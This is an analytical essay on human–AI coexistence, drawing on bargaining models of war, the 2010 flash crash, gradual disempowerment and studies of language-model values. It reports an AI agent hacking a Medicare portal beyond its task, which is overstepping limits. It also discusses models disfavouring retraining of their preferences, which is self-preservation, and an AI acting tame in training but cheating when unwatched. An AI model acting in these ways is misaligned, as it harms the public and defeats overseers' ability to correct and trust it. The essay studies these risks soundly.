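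The commenter extends this to 8 billion AI systems that are each about nine times as powerful as a person. In both cases AI would hold 90% of the total power. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks differing values are dangerous in themselves. It also fits much of the evidence from human populations, where people live peacefully among neighbours whose values vary widely.

Population growth is tolerable partly because the newcomers don't act as a bloc. They disagree with each other at least as much as they disagree with you, so any of them may need your help against the rest. The commenter accepts that the outcome could be very bad if the AI systems were warlike, remained separate from our culture or formed a natural coalition against us.

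Our value as allies also depends on the size of the power gap. If humans hold 10% of the power and two AI factions hold 45% each, each faction needs our support to form a majority. If each system were 900 times as powerful as a person, humans would hold about 0.1%, and our support would matter only when the factions were almost exactly equal. New people have never changed the balance this much, because a baby grows up to be about as strong as everyone else.

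## The objection from speed

A baby also takes about twenty years to grow that strong, which gives everyone else time to adjust. AI systems may gain power much faster. People who worry about this often conflate three claims, though a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. The claims are that power may shift faster than the parties can adjust their deals, that machines may act faster than people can respond, and that institutions may drift away from what people want faster than people can correct them.

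### When power shifts faster than deals can adjust

Two sides that agree on who would win a fight can always find a settlement both prefer to fighting, as the bargaining range showed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained that they may fight anyway because of a commitment problem. A side that grows stronger will want to reopen the settlement, and if nobody can hold it to its promises, its rival may prefer to fight early, while its own chance of winning is still good.

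Suppose two sides divide a prize worth 1 point in every round, and each values the next round at 0.9 of this one, so the whole series is worth 10 points. If they go to war, each side loses 1 point and the winner keeps the prize from then on. One side has a 60% chance of winning now, but only a 20% chance from the next round onwards.

If the weakening side fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 points. If it waits, its rival will offer it only enough to stop it fighting later, which is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 point, or 0.9 at today's value. Even if the rival also gives up this round's entire prize of 1 point, waiting is worth only 1.9 points, so the weakening side attacks. Both sides would do better with a permanent 60–40 split, which gives them 6 and 4 points, than with war, which gives them 5 and 3, but the rival can't credibly promise to keep to that split once it is stronger.

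If the weakening side's chance of winning falls only to 55%, it can count on 4.5 points from the next round. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05, and peace can hold. The weakening side will tolerate a fall of at most about 5.6 percentage points.

Neither side's values change in Fearon's account. He stresses that the two sides understand each other's motives perfectly, and that the weakening side fears the peace it will have to accept rather than a later attack.

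The rising side's values still matter, though. The weakening side will wait only if it expects at least 44% of the prize in every later round. When its chance of winning is 20%, its threat to fight secures only 10%. If it could trust its rival to leave it 44% out of kindness or fairness, it would have no reason to attack, however far power shifted. Peace therefore depends more on the rising side's goodwill when power shifts faster.

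A side that is almost certain to win today tolerates even less. At a 99% chance of winning, it can tolerate a fall of at most 1.2 points, because it could already take nearly everything and its rival can offer it little in return for waiting. People who can still switch off an AI system but expect to lose that ability are in roughly this position, as is a country that sees a rival about to build superintelligence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that such commitment problems create a significant risk of war before anyone has built superintelligence.

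### Slower growth and longer horizons

Faster negotiation would not solve the problem. If the two sides divide the prize ten times as often, in rounds a tenth as long, the tolerable fall over the same stretch of time is still 5.6 points, because the rival can hand over only what the prize yields in that time.

Slower growth helps. If the fall from 60% to 20% is spread over six rounds, with no single step too large, the weakening side never does better by attacking. At the fastest safe pace, the rising side must hand over almost the whole prize during those six rounds, but it still does better than it would by fighting. Fearon notes that a rising state may have a reason to limit its own strength, or give some of it away, to avoid an attack. Similarly, an AI developer that slowed its deployment could be protecting itself as well as others.

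Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a general rule that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one round by more than the surplus that peace preserves. In his model, war destroys a share of the prize and the weakening side makes the offers, so it keeps more of the benefit of peace. If war destroys 10% of the prize, very patient sides fight once the shift exceeds about 11 percentage points. If war destroys 20%, the limit is 25 points, and if it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough to cause war.

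A first-strike advantage has the same effect, because a side that holds back gives its opponent the chance to strike first. When war destroys 10% of the prize, no agreement is safe if striking first rather than second improves a side's chance of winning by more than about 11 percentage points. Weapons that work in seconds could easily give such an advantage. Repeated dealings don't help, since the victim of a successful attack may not survive to retaliate.

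Another reply is that fast, long-lived agents would care more about the distant future and so have more to lose from conflict. Patience makes cooperation easier in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it can make it harder when power is shifting. In the table, the losses from war are still a tenth of everything at stake, and the initial chance of winning is again 60%.

| Discount factor | Largest tolerable fall in one round |
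|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 points |
| 0.8 | 12.5 points |
| 0.9 | 5.6 points |
| 0.99 | 0.5 points |

An impatient side that expects to lose power will accept a generous concession now, but a patient one will give more weight to the many bad rounds that follow. Patience is therefore reassuring in an AI system that expects the balance of power to stay the same, and less reassuring in one that expects people to retrain or replace it soon.

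Speed might not make agents patient. Suppose an AI thinks 100 times as fast as a person and discounts the future by 1% for each year it experiences. It experiences 100 years in each calendar year, so it values a payoff one calendar year away at about 37% of the same payoff now. If it dealt with people once a year, that would be below the 50% that indifferent players needed to cooperate.

These models describe states, and the historical evidence for them relies on judgment. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But the United States overtook Britain peacefully, so a large shift in power doesn't always lead to war.

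### When machines act faster than people can respond

Even if the balance of power is steady, a fast system can do harm before anyone intervenes. The longest record of this comes from financial markets. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and rebounded within about 36 minutes. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) reconstruct the event in *The Flash Crash*.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to make up 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price, so it would sell faster when others traded faster. Trading volume during the crash was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day, and the futures fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. High-frequency traders, whose computers can react within milliseconds, didn't cause the crash, but Kirilenko and colleagues found that they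 worsened it by getting their orders in ahead of slower traders. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, defended the fund, pointing out that the fund made less than 5% of the sales in the steepest three and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28, the exchange's software automatically stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so the recovery began before the original seller had stopped. We can't know what would have happened without the pause, but the timing makes it likely that five seconds were enough to break the spiral.

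People hadn't needed to react at machine speed, because they had written the rule in advance. But the rule covered only the futures. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Benzinga's *SEC Report* records that the market-wide circuit breakers were never triggered. Regulators soon extended the idea to individual stocks, with a five-minute halt after a 10% swing within five minutes (CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that official advisers also warned that a five-second pause might be too short if major news moved the market.

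A trading halt works because every order has to pass through the exchange, and it helps that prices can recover. An AI agent working across the internet may not pass through any single point where it could be stopped, and some harms, such as the theft of a secret file, can't be undone.

### A break-in that took three months to reach the top

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Its task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from another agency, then hacked the Medicare portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates what happened next, using documents released by the government.

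| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the break-in on 19 June until OpenAI's security team had recorded it | up to 54 days |
| From that record until OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare | at least 29 days |
| Until staff at the agency noticed the email | almost 36 hours |
| Until the prime minister's office heard | about another week |

The break-in happened between about 4 and 5 in the morning. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. In Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

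This is a weak example of machines acting too fast for people to respond, because hardly any of the 92 days had to do with how fast people can think. For most of that time, either nobody had spotted the problem or those who had hadn't told anyone outside the company. Both delays are much easier to shorten than human reaction times. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large AI developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. A similar deadline, counted from the day OpenAI recorded the break-in, would have saved about 26 days but would not have shortened the 54 days before that. Australia plans penalties for AI companies that fail to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly", and these will also depend on companies looking for incidents.

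### Institutions can speed up too

If AI makes attacks faster, it can also make defence faster. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* describes an Australian government advisory, which warns that frontier AI is cutting the time an attack takes from days to hours and recommends fixing long-neglected security basics. NCSC New Zealand's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI* advises organisations to install security updates automatically where this would cause little disruption. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* asks boards to accept more brief outages so that staff can fix weaknesses sooner.

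All of this advice accepts small, reversible mistakes for the sake of speed, because automatic defences inevitably raise false alarms. OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A monitor that wrongly stopped only one run in 100,000 would stop 10,000 harmless ones in every billion. That is tolerable if each stop is a short pause for a closer look, but not if it wipes a system or launches a counterattack. In separate guidance on using AI for defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns that poorly designed systems can open new routes for attack, for instance through "automated actions without adequate safeguards".

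The best division of labour is probably the one the futures exchange used, in which people choose the rule, a machine applies it immediately, and people review the result. This gets harder if the review also has to happen at machine speed. An institution that let AI make its judgments would be fast enough, but people would then depend on that AI's values.

### When institutions drift

Handing over those judgments may be dangerous even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they need people to do the work. Wages have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending has recently made up about 70%. A government that depends on taxes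 from its citizens' work has a reason to keep those citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content.

If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that reason weakens. A state that mainly taxes AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, much as the farmers who shared their beer in Chassang's simulation lost ground to those who kept it. The richer firms can then influence laws and public opinion in their favour. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay wealthy for a while and still lose their say over what the economy produces. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food. Even without being conquered, they would have lost any real power to refuse, which is the test of domination.

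Whether this happens depends on how fast institutions drift compared with how fast people correct them. Suppose we score the gap between what a country's people want and what its institutions do from 0, where the institutions do what people want, to 100, where they ignore people completely. If pressure from AI widened the gap by 2 points a year and people corrected a fifth of it each year, the gap would settle at 10, since a fifth of 10 is 2.

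But people also lose influence as the gap grows. Suppose that at a gap of G they can correct only

0.2 × G × (1 − G/100)

points a year. This is never more than 5 points, which it reaches at a gap of 50. With a drift of 2 points a year, the gap now settles at about 11, and with a drift of 4 at about 28. With a drift of 6 it never settles. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a small increase in speed can turn a tolerable gap into a complete loss of control. The warning signs could also mislead. At a drift of 6, the gap widens more and more slowly until it reaches 50, where it grows by only 1 point a year, and anyone watching might conclude that the problem was nearly over. After that it speeds up again.

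### Whether people would push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such scenarios underestimate people, and objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but none that would slow the process down. Societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. In the example, people would then correct more as the gap grew, not less.

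This is a fair objection to treating the slide as inevitable, but it isn't very reassuring about coexistence. Jedlička expects resistance to bring major social conflict, and suggests that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI arrives, just as a rumour can bring down a sound bank. Because of the commitment problem, a group that expects to become powerless has a reason to fight early.

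*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of the argument "unconvincing as stated" but treats the wider scenario as possibly plausible. An obvious reply to the economic part is that people could live on shares in AI companies or on taxes the state collects from them. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* compares such replies to a shell game because they move the problem from one institution to another. The state is supposed to rescue the economy, and culture is supposed to keep the state accountable, but all three are coming to rely less on people at the same time. I find this persuasive as a warning against easy answers, though it doesn't show that every safeguard would fail.

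The starting point also matters. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* notes that the argument assumes institutions already serve people well enough for corrections to work. In the example with a drift of 4 points a year, a country whose gap starts above about 72 never recovers, while one that starts lower settles at 28. The same essay describes Subramanyam Sahoo's argument that the ability to correct may itself weaken. On this account, people delegate to AI because it is more efficient than they are, lose the skills they no longer use, and so find it increasingly hard to resist.

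Slower deployment would help if it brought the drift below the rate that people can correct. In the example, cutting the drift from 6 points a year to 4 prevents the loss of control, but cutting it from 10 to 6 only delays that loss, unless people use the extra time to strengthen their institutions. A single firm that slowed down would probably lose customers to its rivals, so any limit on speed would have to apply to every firm, and people would have to impose it while they still had enough influence.

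## The objection from the lack of a shared evolutionary history

Nearly all the evidence on how much divergence a group can tolerate comes from people living with people, or from animals living with their own species. The parties had similar brains and bodies and had inherited the same social instincts. An AI system does not share our evolutionary history, so it may differ from us in ways that no study of human neighbours would reveal. On this objection, peace between people who disagree about religion or child-rearing is weak evidence about coexistence with AI, because those people already share most of what keeps the peace.

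### Why people may be more alike than they seem

Yudkowsky gave a genetic argument for this in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). Suppose a trait needs six genes working together, and each occurs in 10% of the population. Only one individual in a million has all six, so natural selection can hardly ever favour the combination. If each gene occurs in 99% of the population, 94% of individuals have the full set. In a species that reproduces sexually, complicated machinery therefore has to be almost universal, and individuals differ mainly in small adjustments to it. Yudkowsky thinks this applies to brains too. People in every known culture feel joy and anger, and anthropologists take it for granted that a newly contacted tribe tells stories. His one exception is differences between the sexes. *On Universality and Uniqueness* similarly treats human nature and individual variation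 as products of evolution.

Some readers objected that selection can preserve several types within a species. If each type does well while rare and badly once common, none takes over, and some differences in personality may persist for this reason. Yudkowsky agreed that the argument doesn't cover culture, because people can redesign a custom in one large step. Honeybees suggest another gap in the argument. A queen and a worker can have the same genes but behave quite differently, because workers fed them differently as larvae.

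But the objection requires only that people have far more in common with each other than with an AI, which is hard to dispute. Surveys of values can't measure this common ground, because they measure how people rank human concerns, not whether they have them. When researchers report that two people's values are far apart, they mean far apart for humans. Shared instincts clearly don't guarantee peace, since the chimpanzees at Ngogo had them and fought anyway, but peace might still depend on them.

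Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extended the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers adjust an AI until its behaviour scores well rather than writing goals into it, so they get whatever motives happened to produce that behaviour. Evolution worked in a similar way when it favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food. We ended up with a taste for sweetness, which we can now satisfy with sucralose, which provides almost no energy. An AI trained to please its users might likewise want something that merely coincided with pleasing them during training. The comparison is good evidence that a training process can miss its target, but weaker evidence about how far it will miss, since most people still eat real food.

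### The desire for approval

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, identifies an instinct that AI systems might lack, which he calls Approval Reward. In his account, the brain rewards us when someone who is paying attention to us seems pleased with us, and also when we only imagine someone being pleased. Somebody saving up for a car therefore enjoys the saving itself, because friends would admire it. The same instinct makes people proud of following a norm when nobody is watching, and willing to punish those who break it.

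Byrnes doubts that ordinary training would produce this. If you secretly reward a robot whenever you notice it following a rule, he expects it to learn a desire to be noticed following the rule, which leaves it free to cheat when you aren't looking.

Byrnes argues that human institutions rely on this instinct much more than on clever design. Suppose a conviction for theft requires an honest police officer, an honest prosecutor and an honest judge. All three will be honest in 97% of cases if 99% of people in each job are honest, but in only one case in eight if half are. Byrnes thinks that about 99% of people follow and enforce norms for their own sake, and that no existing institution would survive if everyone in it was constantly looking for profitable ways to cheat. He points out that outsiders have repeatedly given corrupt countries good constitutions without making them less corrupt.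 His argument conflicts with the view of Hadfield and colleagues that selfish people can sustain a legal order if they expect each other to enforce it.

The figure of 99% is Byrnes's own estimate. It fits the lowest estimates of psychopathy, about 1% of adults, but is harder to square with the public goods experiments, where free riders were far more common, though keeping your own tokens in an anonymous game may not feel like breaking a norm. The instinct also supports whatever norm prevails, good or bad.

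Byrnes expects future systems that match human abilities across the board to lack this instinct unless somebody deliberately builds it in, and nobody yet knows how. But his forecast doesn't cover language models, because he doesn't expect them to reach that level. He accepts that these models, which learn largely by imitating people, already behave to some extent as if they wanted approval, and he takes no position on whether that will last. They have improved so much since he wrote this that the case he set aside, in which they do match human abilities, now seems the most important one.

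### What language models learn from human writing

Language models didn't evolve with us, but they learned from an enormous record of what people want, admire and condemn. They could therefore have acquired something like human values without human genes. Researchers have tried to measure how far they have done so.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. A model answering at random would have circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models had them in fewer than 1%. More capable models also had more similar preferences, perhaps because they had learned from much the same text.

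Some of these preferences were familiar. Larger models tended to discount the future as people do, steeply at first and then more gradually, and more capable models were generally more averse to gaining power by force. Others were alarming. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones, and its own well-being more than that of a middle-class American. More capable models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had changed a lot, which would be worrying if it affected how they responded to retraining.

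Mazeika and colleagues inferred these exchange rates by fitting curves to many hypothetical choices, each answered with a single letter. GPT-4o might deny having any such preference if asked directly. The rates reveal a worrying bias, but they don't establish that the model would sacrifice ten Americans if it had the chance.

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied real use instead. They had Anthropic's Claude label the values that Claude itself expressed in 308,210 conversations from February 2025, and found 3,307 distinct values. The most common were helpfulness and professionalism, each present in about 23% of conversations. When users expressed values, Claude supported them about two-thirds of the time and resisted them about 8% of the time, mostly when somebody wanted harmful or unethical material. These results are reassuring about everyday behaviour, but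 they mainly describe how Claude does its job and don't show what it would do if it had great power.

Anthropic has since compared several Claude models across the 20 languages most used on its site. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the study covered 309,815 conversations from May 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more inclined to affirm users' ideas, while Opus 4.7 more often questioned their assumptions. The same business plan might get noticeably different feedback in Hindi and in Russian. But the study's four dimensions captured only about 15% of the variation left after accounting for the task, the topic and the user's own values.

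### Where models differ from people

The clearest difference is that models are much more alike than people are. Huang and colleagues found that every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or more on the Reddit dilemmas described earlier, whether the developers were American or Chinese. Zhang and colleagues found, in their World Values Survey comparison, that most of the leading commercial models were closest to the rarest human type, people who score high on stimulation, power and self-direction.

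They also found that 11 of 21 models gave less varied answers than any national population did. That comparison is a little unfair, since one person answering the same questions repeatedly would also vary less than a country. The similarity between different models matters more, because AI systems with nearly identical values could more easily act as a bloc.

To find out what models prefer when a choice has consequences, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. Many of the results sound human:

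- Models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task if it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative. This tendency was stronger in more capable models.
- They strongly preferred questions that called for the kind of thing they write when told to write whatever they like.
- They avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. By the paper's scoring, a model would choose such a question only about one time in seven over an otherwise similar one without that drawback.

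Wang and colleagues couldn't trace many of these preferences to the aims of training. Developers often reward models for doing tedious work, and they had no obvious reason to make models dislike real estate tasks, which ranked last among nine sectors. This supports the claim that training gives models motives nobody intended, although the ones found here are mild. These preferences may even help people and AI systems get along. Salib and Goldstein, who helped supervise the study, have argued for trade with AI, and you can only trade with an agent that prefers some things to others.

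### Whether a model's stated values predict its conduct

A model's account of its own values is weak evidence of how it will act. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) found that models claimed to be altruistic 77.5% of the time but acted altruistically 65.6% of the time. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested models on 4,941 scenarios and found that the models' dialogue often departed from their stated values, even when the models had first reasoned explicitly about those values.

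Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, checked whether models know anything about themselves in particular. They gave 12 models nine kinds of test, such as one that measured whether a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. They then compared several ways of predicting the situations in which a model would show each behavior most often.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
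|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI systems in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI systems in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

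A model's answer about itself was therefore no better a guide than its answer about AI in general. It was also more flattering, since models gave rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower when asked about themselves. People are poor judges of themselves too, as the weak match between their professed values and their choices showed, but we have far more experience of correcting for it.

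Choices predict conduct better than self-descriptions do. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) ranked models' values by what they chose in 3,000 dilemmas. The rankings helped predict risky behaviour, including in a separate set of tests. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

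It is less clear whether preferences affect how hard a model works. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. But *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' persistence at a task that earned a donation depended on who would receive the money.

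The reply that appeals to human writing is therefore partly right. Today's models rank many things roughly as people do, and they mostly act on those rankings in ordinary conversations. But the measurements cover only situations that researchers thought to test, and a system could match us in all of them and still differ elsewhere. How much that would matter depends on how hard the system pursues its goals, as Carlsmith argued about slightly wrong values.

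### Values that competition might produce

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in December 2025 that AI systems might develop recognisable values even without learning them from us. In his view, human kindness, loyalty and anger at cheats exist because groups that cooperated outcompeted those that didn't. Cooperation has evolved independently many times. If no single AI takes over and many compete, they will face similar pressures and may develop their own versions of trust and reputation.

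Millidge also doesn't expect competition to make every AI the same. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single kind has replaced the rest. When one kind becomes common, others evolve to exploit its weaknesses.

Millidge names several conditions that AI systems might not meet. People need rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't always work out whether they would get caught. An AI that could work this out might cooperate for as long as it benefited from doing so, without having anything we would call a value. An AI much stronger than its rivals would also gain less from cooperation. Systems that could merge or read each other's minds might not need trust, and two systems that each cared about only one thing would have little to trade.

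Critics of the argument replied that people easily drop habits that are no longer useful. A child who relies on parents for lifts stops asking after learning to drive, and an AI that cooperated only because it was useful, rather than because it cared about its allies as a friend would, could abandon them just as readily. Evolution could also have produced very different instincts for solving the same problems, just as crabs and mice both walk but on very different legs.

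Coexistence depends more on whom the cooperation includes than on whether we would recognise the motives behind it. Companies have reputations and keep contracts, but a world containing only companies would benefit no one. People became extremely good at cooperating with each other but extended little of that cooperation to other animals. In Chassang's simulations, farms run by AI went on trading with each other after they had largely stopped sharing with humans, who had nothing to offer in return. Millidge's argument is therefore a better reason to expect order among AI systems than to expect them to include us in it.

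### Partnerships between species

Some species cooperate even though they don't share instincts, let alone values. Cleaner wrasse, small reef fish, eat parasites off larger fish known as clients. But they prefer the clients' protective mucus, so their interests conflict at every visit.

In an experiment published in 2005, Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter tested what keeps the cleaners from cheating. They offered cleaners plates carrying two foods, one of which the fish preferred. If a cleaner ate the preferred food, the researchers either removed the plate, as if the client had swum off, or chased the cleaner with it. Under both treatments, cleaners learned to eat more of the less preferred food. A year later, they reported that client fish spent more time near a cleaner they had seen cooperating than near one whose behaviour they hadn't seen. Cleaners also fed more cooperatively when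 cheating would put off the next client.

Wild clients use the same methods. Those that can reach several cleaners go elsewhere after being cheated, and those that can't tend to chase the cleaner that cheated them. Even predators that could swallow a cleaner rarely do, presumably because regular cleaning is worth more than one small meal. This is an encouraging example of a strong party leaving a weak one alone, but it lasts only while the weak one is useful to the strong one.

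Legumes such as soybeans house bacteria in root lumps called nodules. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. This takes energy, so a bacterium could gain by taking the food without doing the work. In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues forced bacteria to "cheat" in this way by surrounding nodules with a gas mixture that contained almost no nitrogen. The bacteria then reproduced about half as much, apparently because the plant had reduced their oxygen supply. With that penalty, cheating benefits a bacterium only if it would otherwise more than double the bacterium's offspring.

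Plants can't share values with bacteria, which also reproduce and evolve much faster. Their partnership survives both differences because the plant controls something the bacteria need, much as honeybee workers keep order by controlling which eggs survive. Cooperation therefore doesn't require partners to have a common nature or to reproduce and evolve at the same speed.

However, these controls evolved over millions of years, during which many partnerships must have failed. Plants that responded badly to cheats left fewer descendants, so the plant doesn't have to understand its bacteria. People can't learn to live with AI that way, since we may not get many attempts and each new model may behave differently from the last.

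Domestication can be much quicker, because one side decides which members of the other get to breed. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. His colleague Lyudmila Trut reported that the experimenters typically let no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed. The tamest class, which like dogs whimpered for attention and licked people, made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation and 35% by the twentieth. The experiment had a head start because its foxes came from fur farms, where people had bred them for decades.

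Training an AI resembles Belyaev's fox breeding more than it resembles the slow evolution of cleaners and legumes, and developers can select among far more candidates than Belyaev could. But breeders and developers both select for the behaviour they see. A fox couldn't work out what the breeders were looking for and act tame until it had cubs, whereas a capable AI might do something similar during training.

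Domestication is also a poor model of coexistence, because the breeders held all the power and decided which foxes reproduced. If AI systems became the stronger side, they might keep us as we keep dogs, perhaps comfortably, but we would no longer have real power to refuse.
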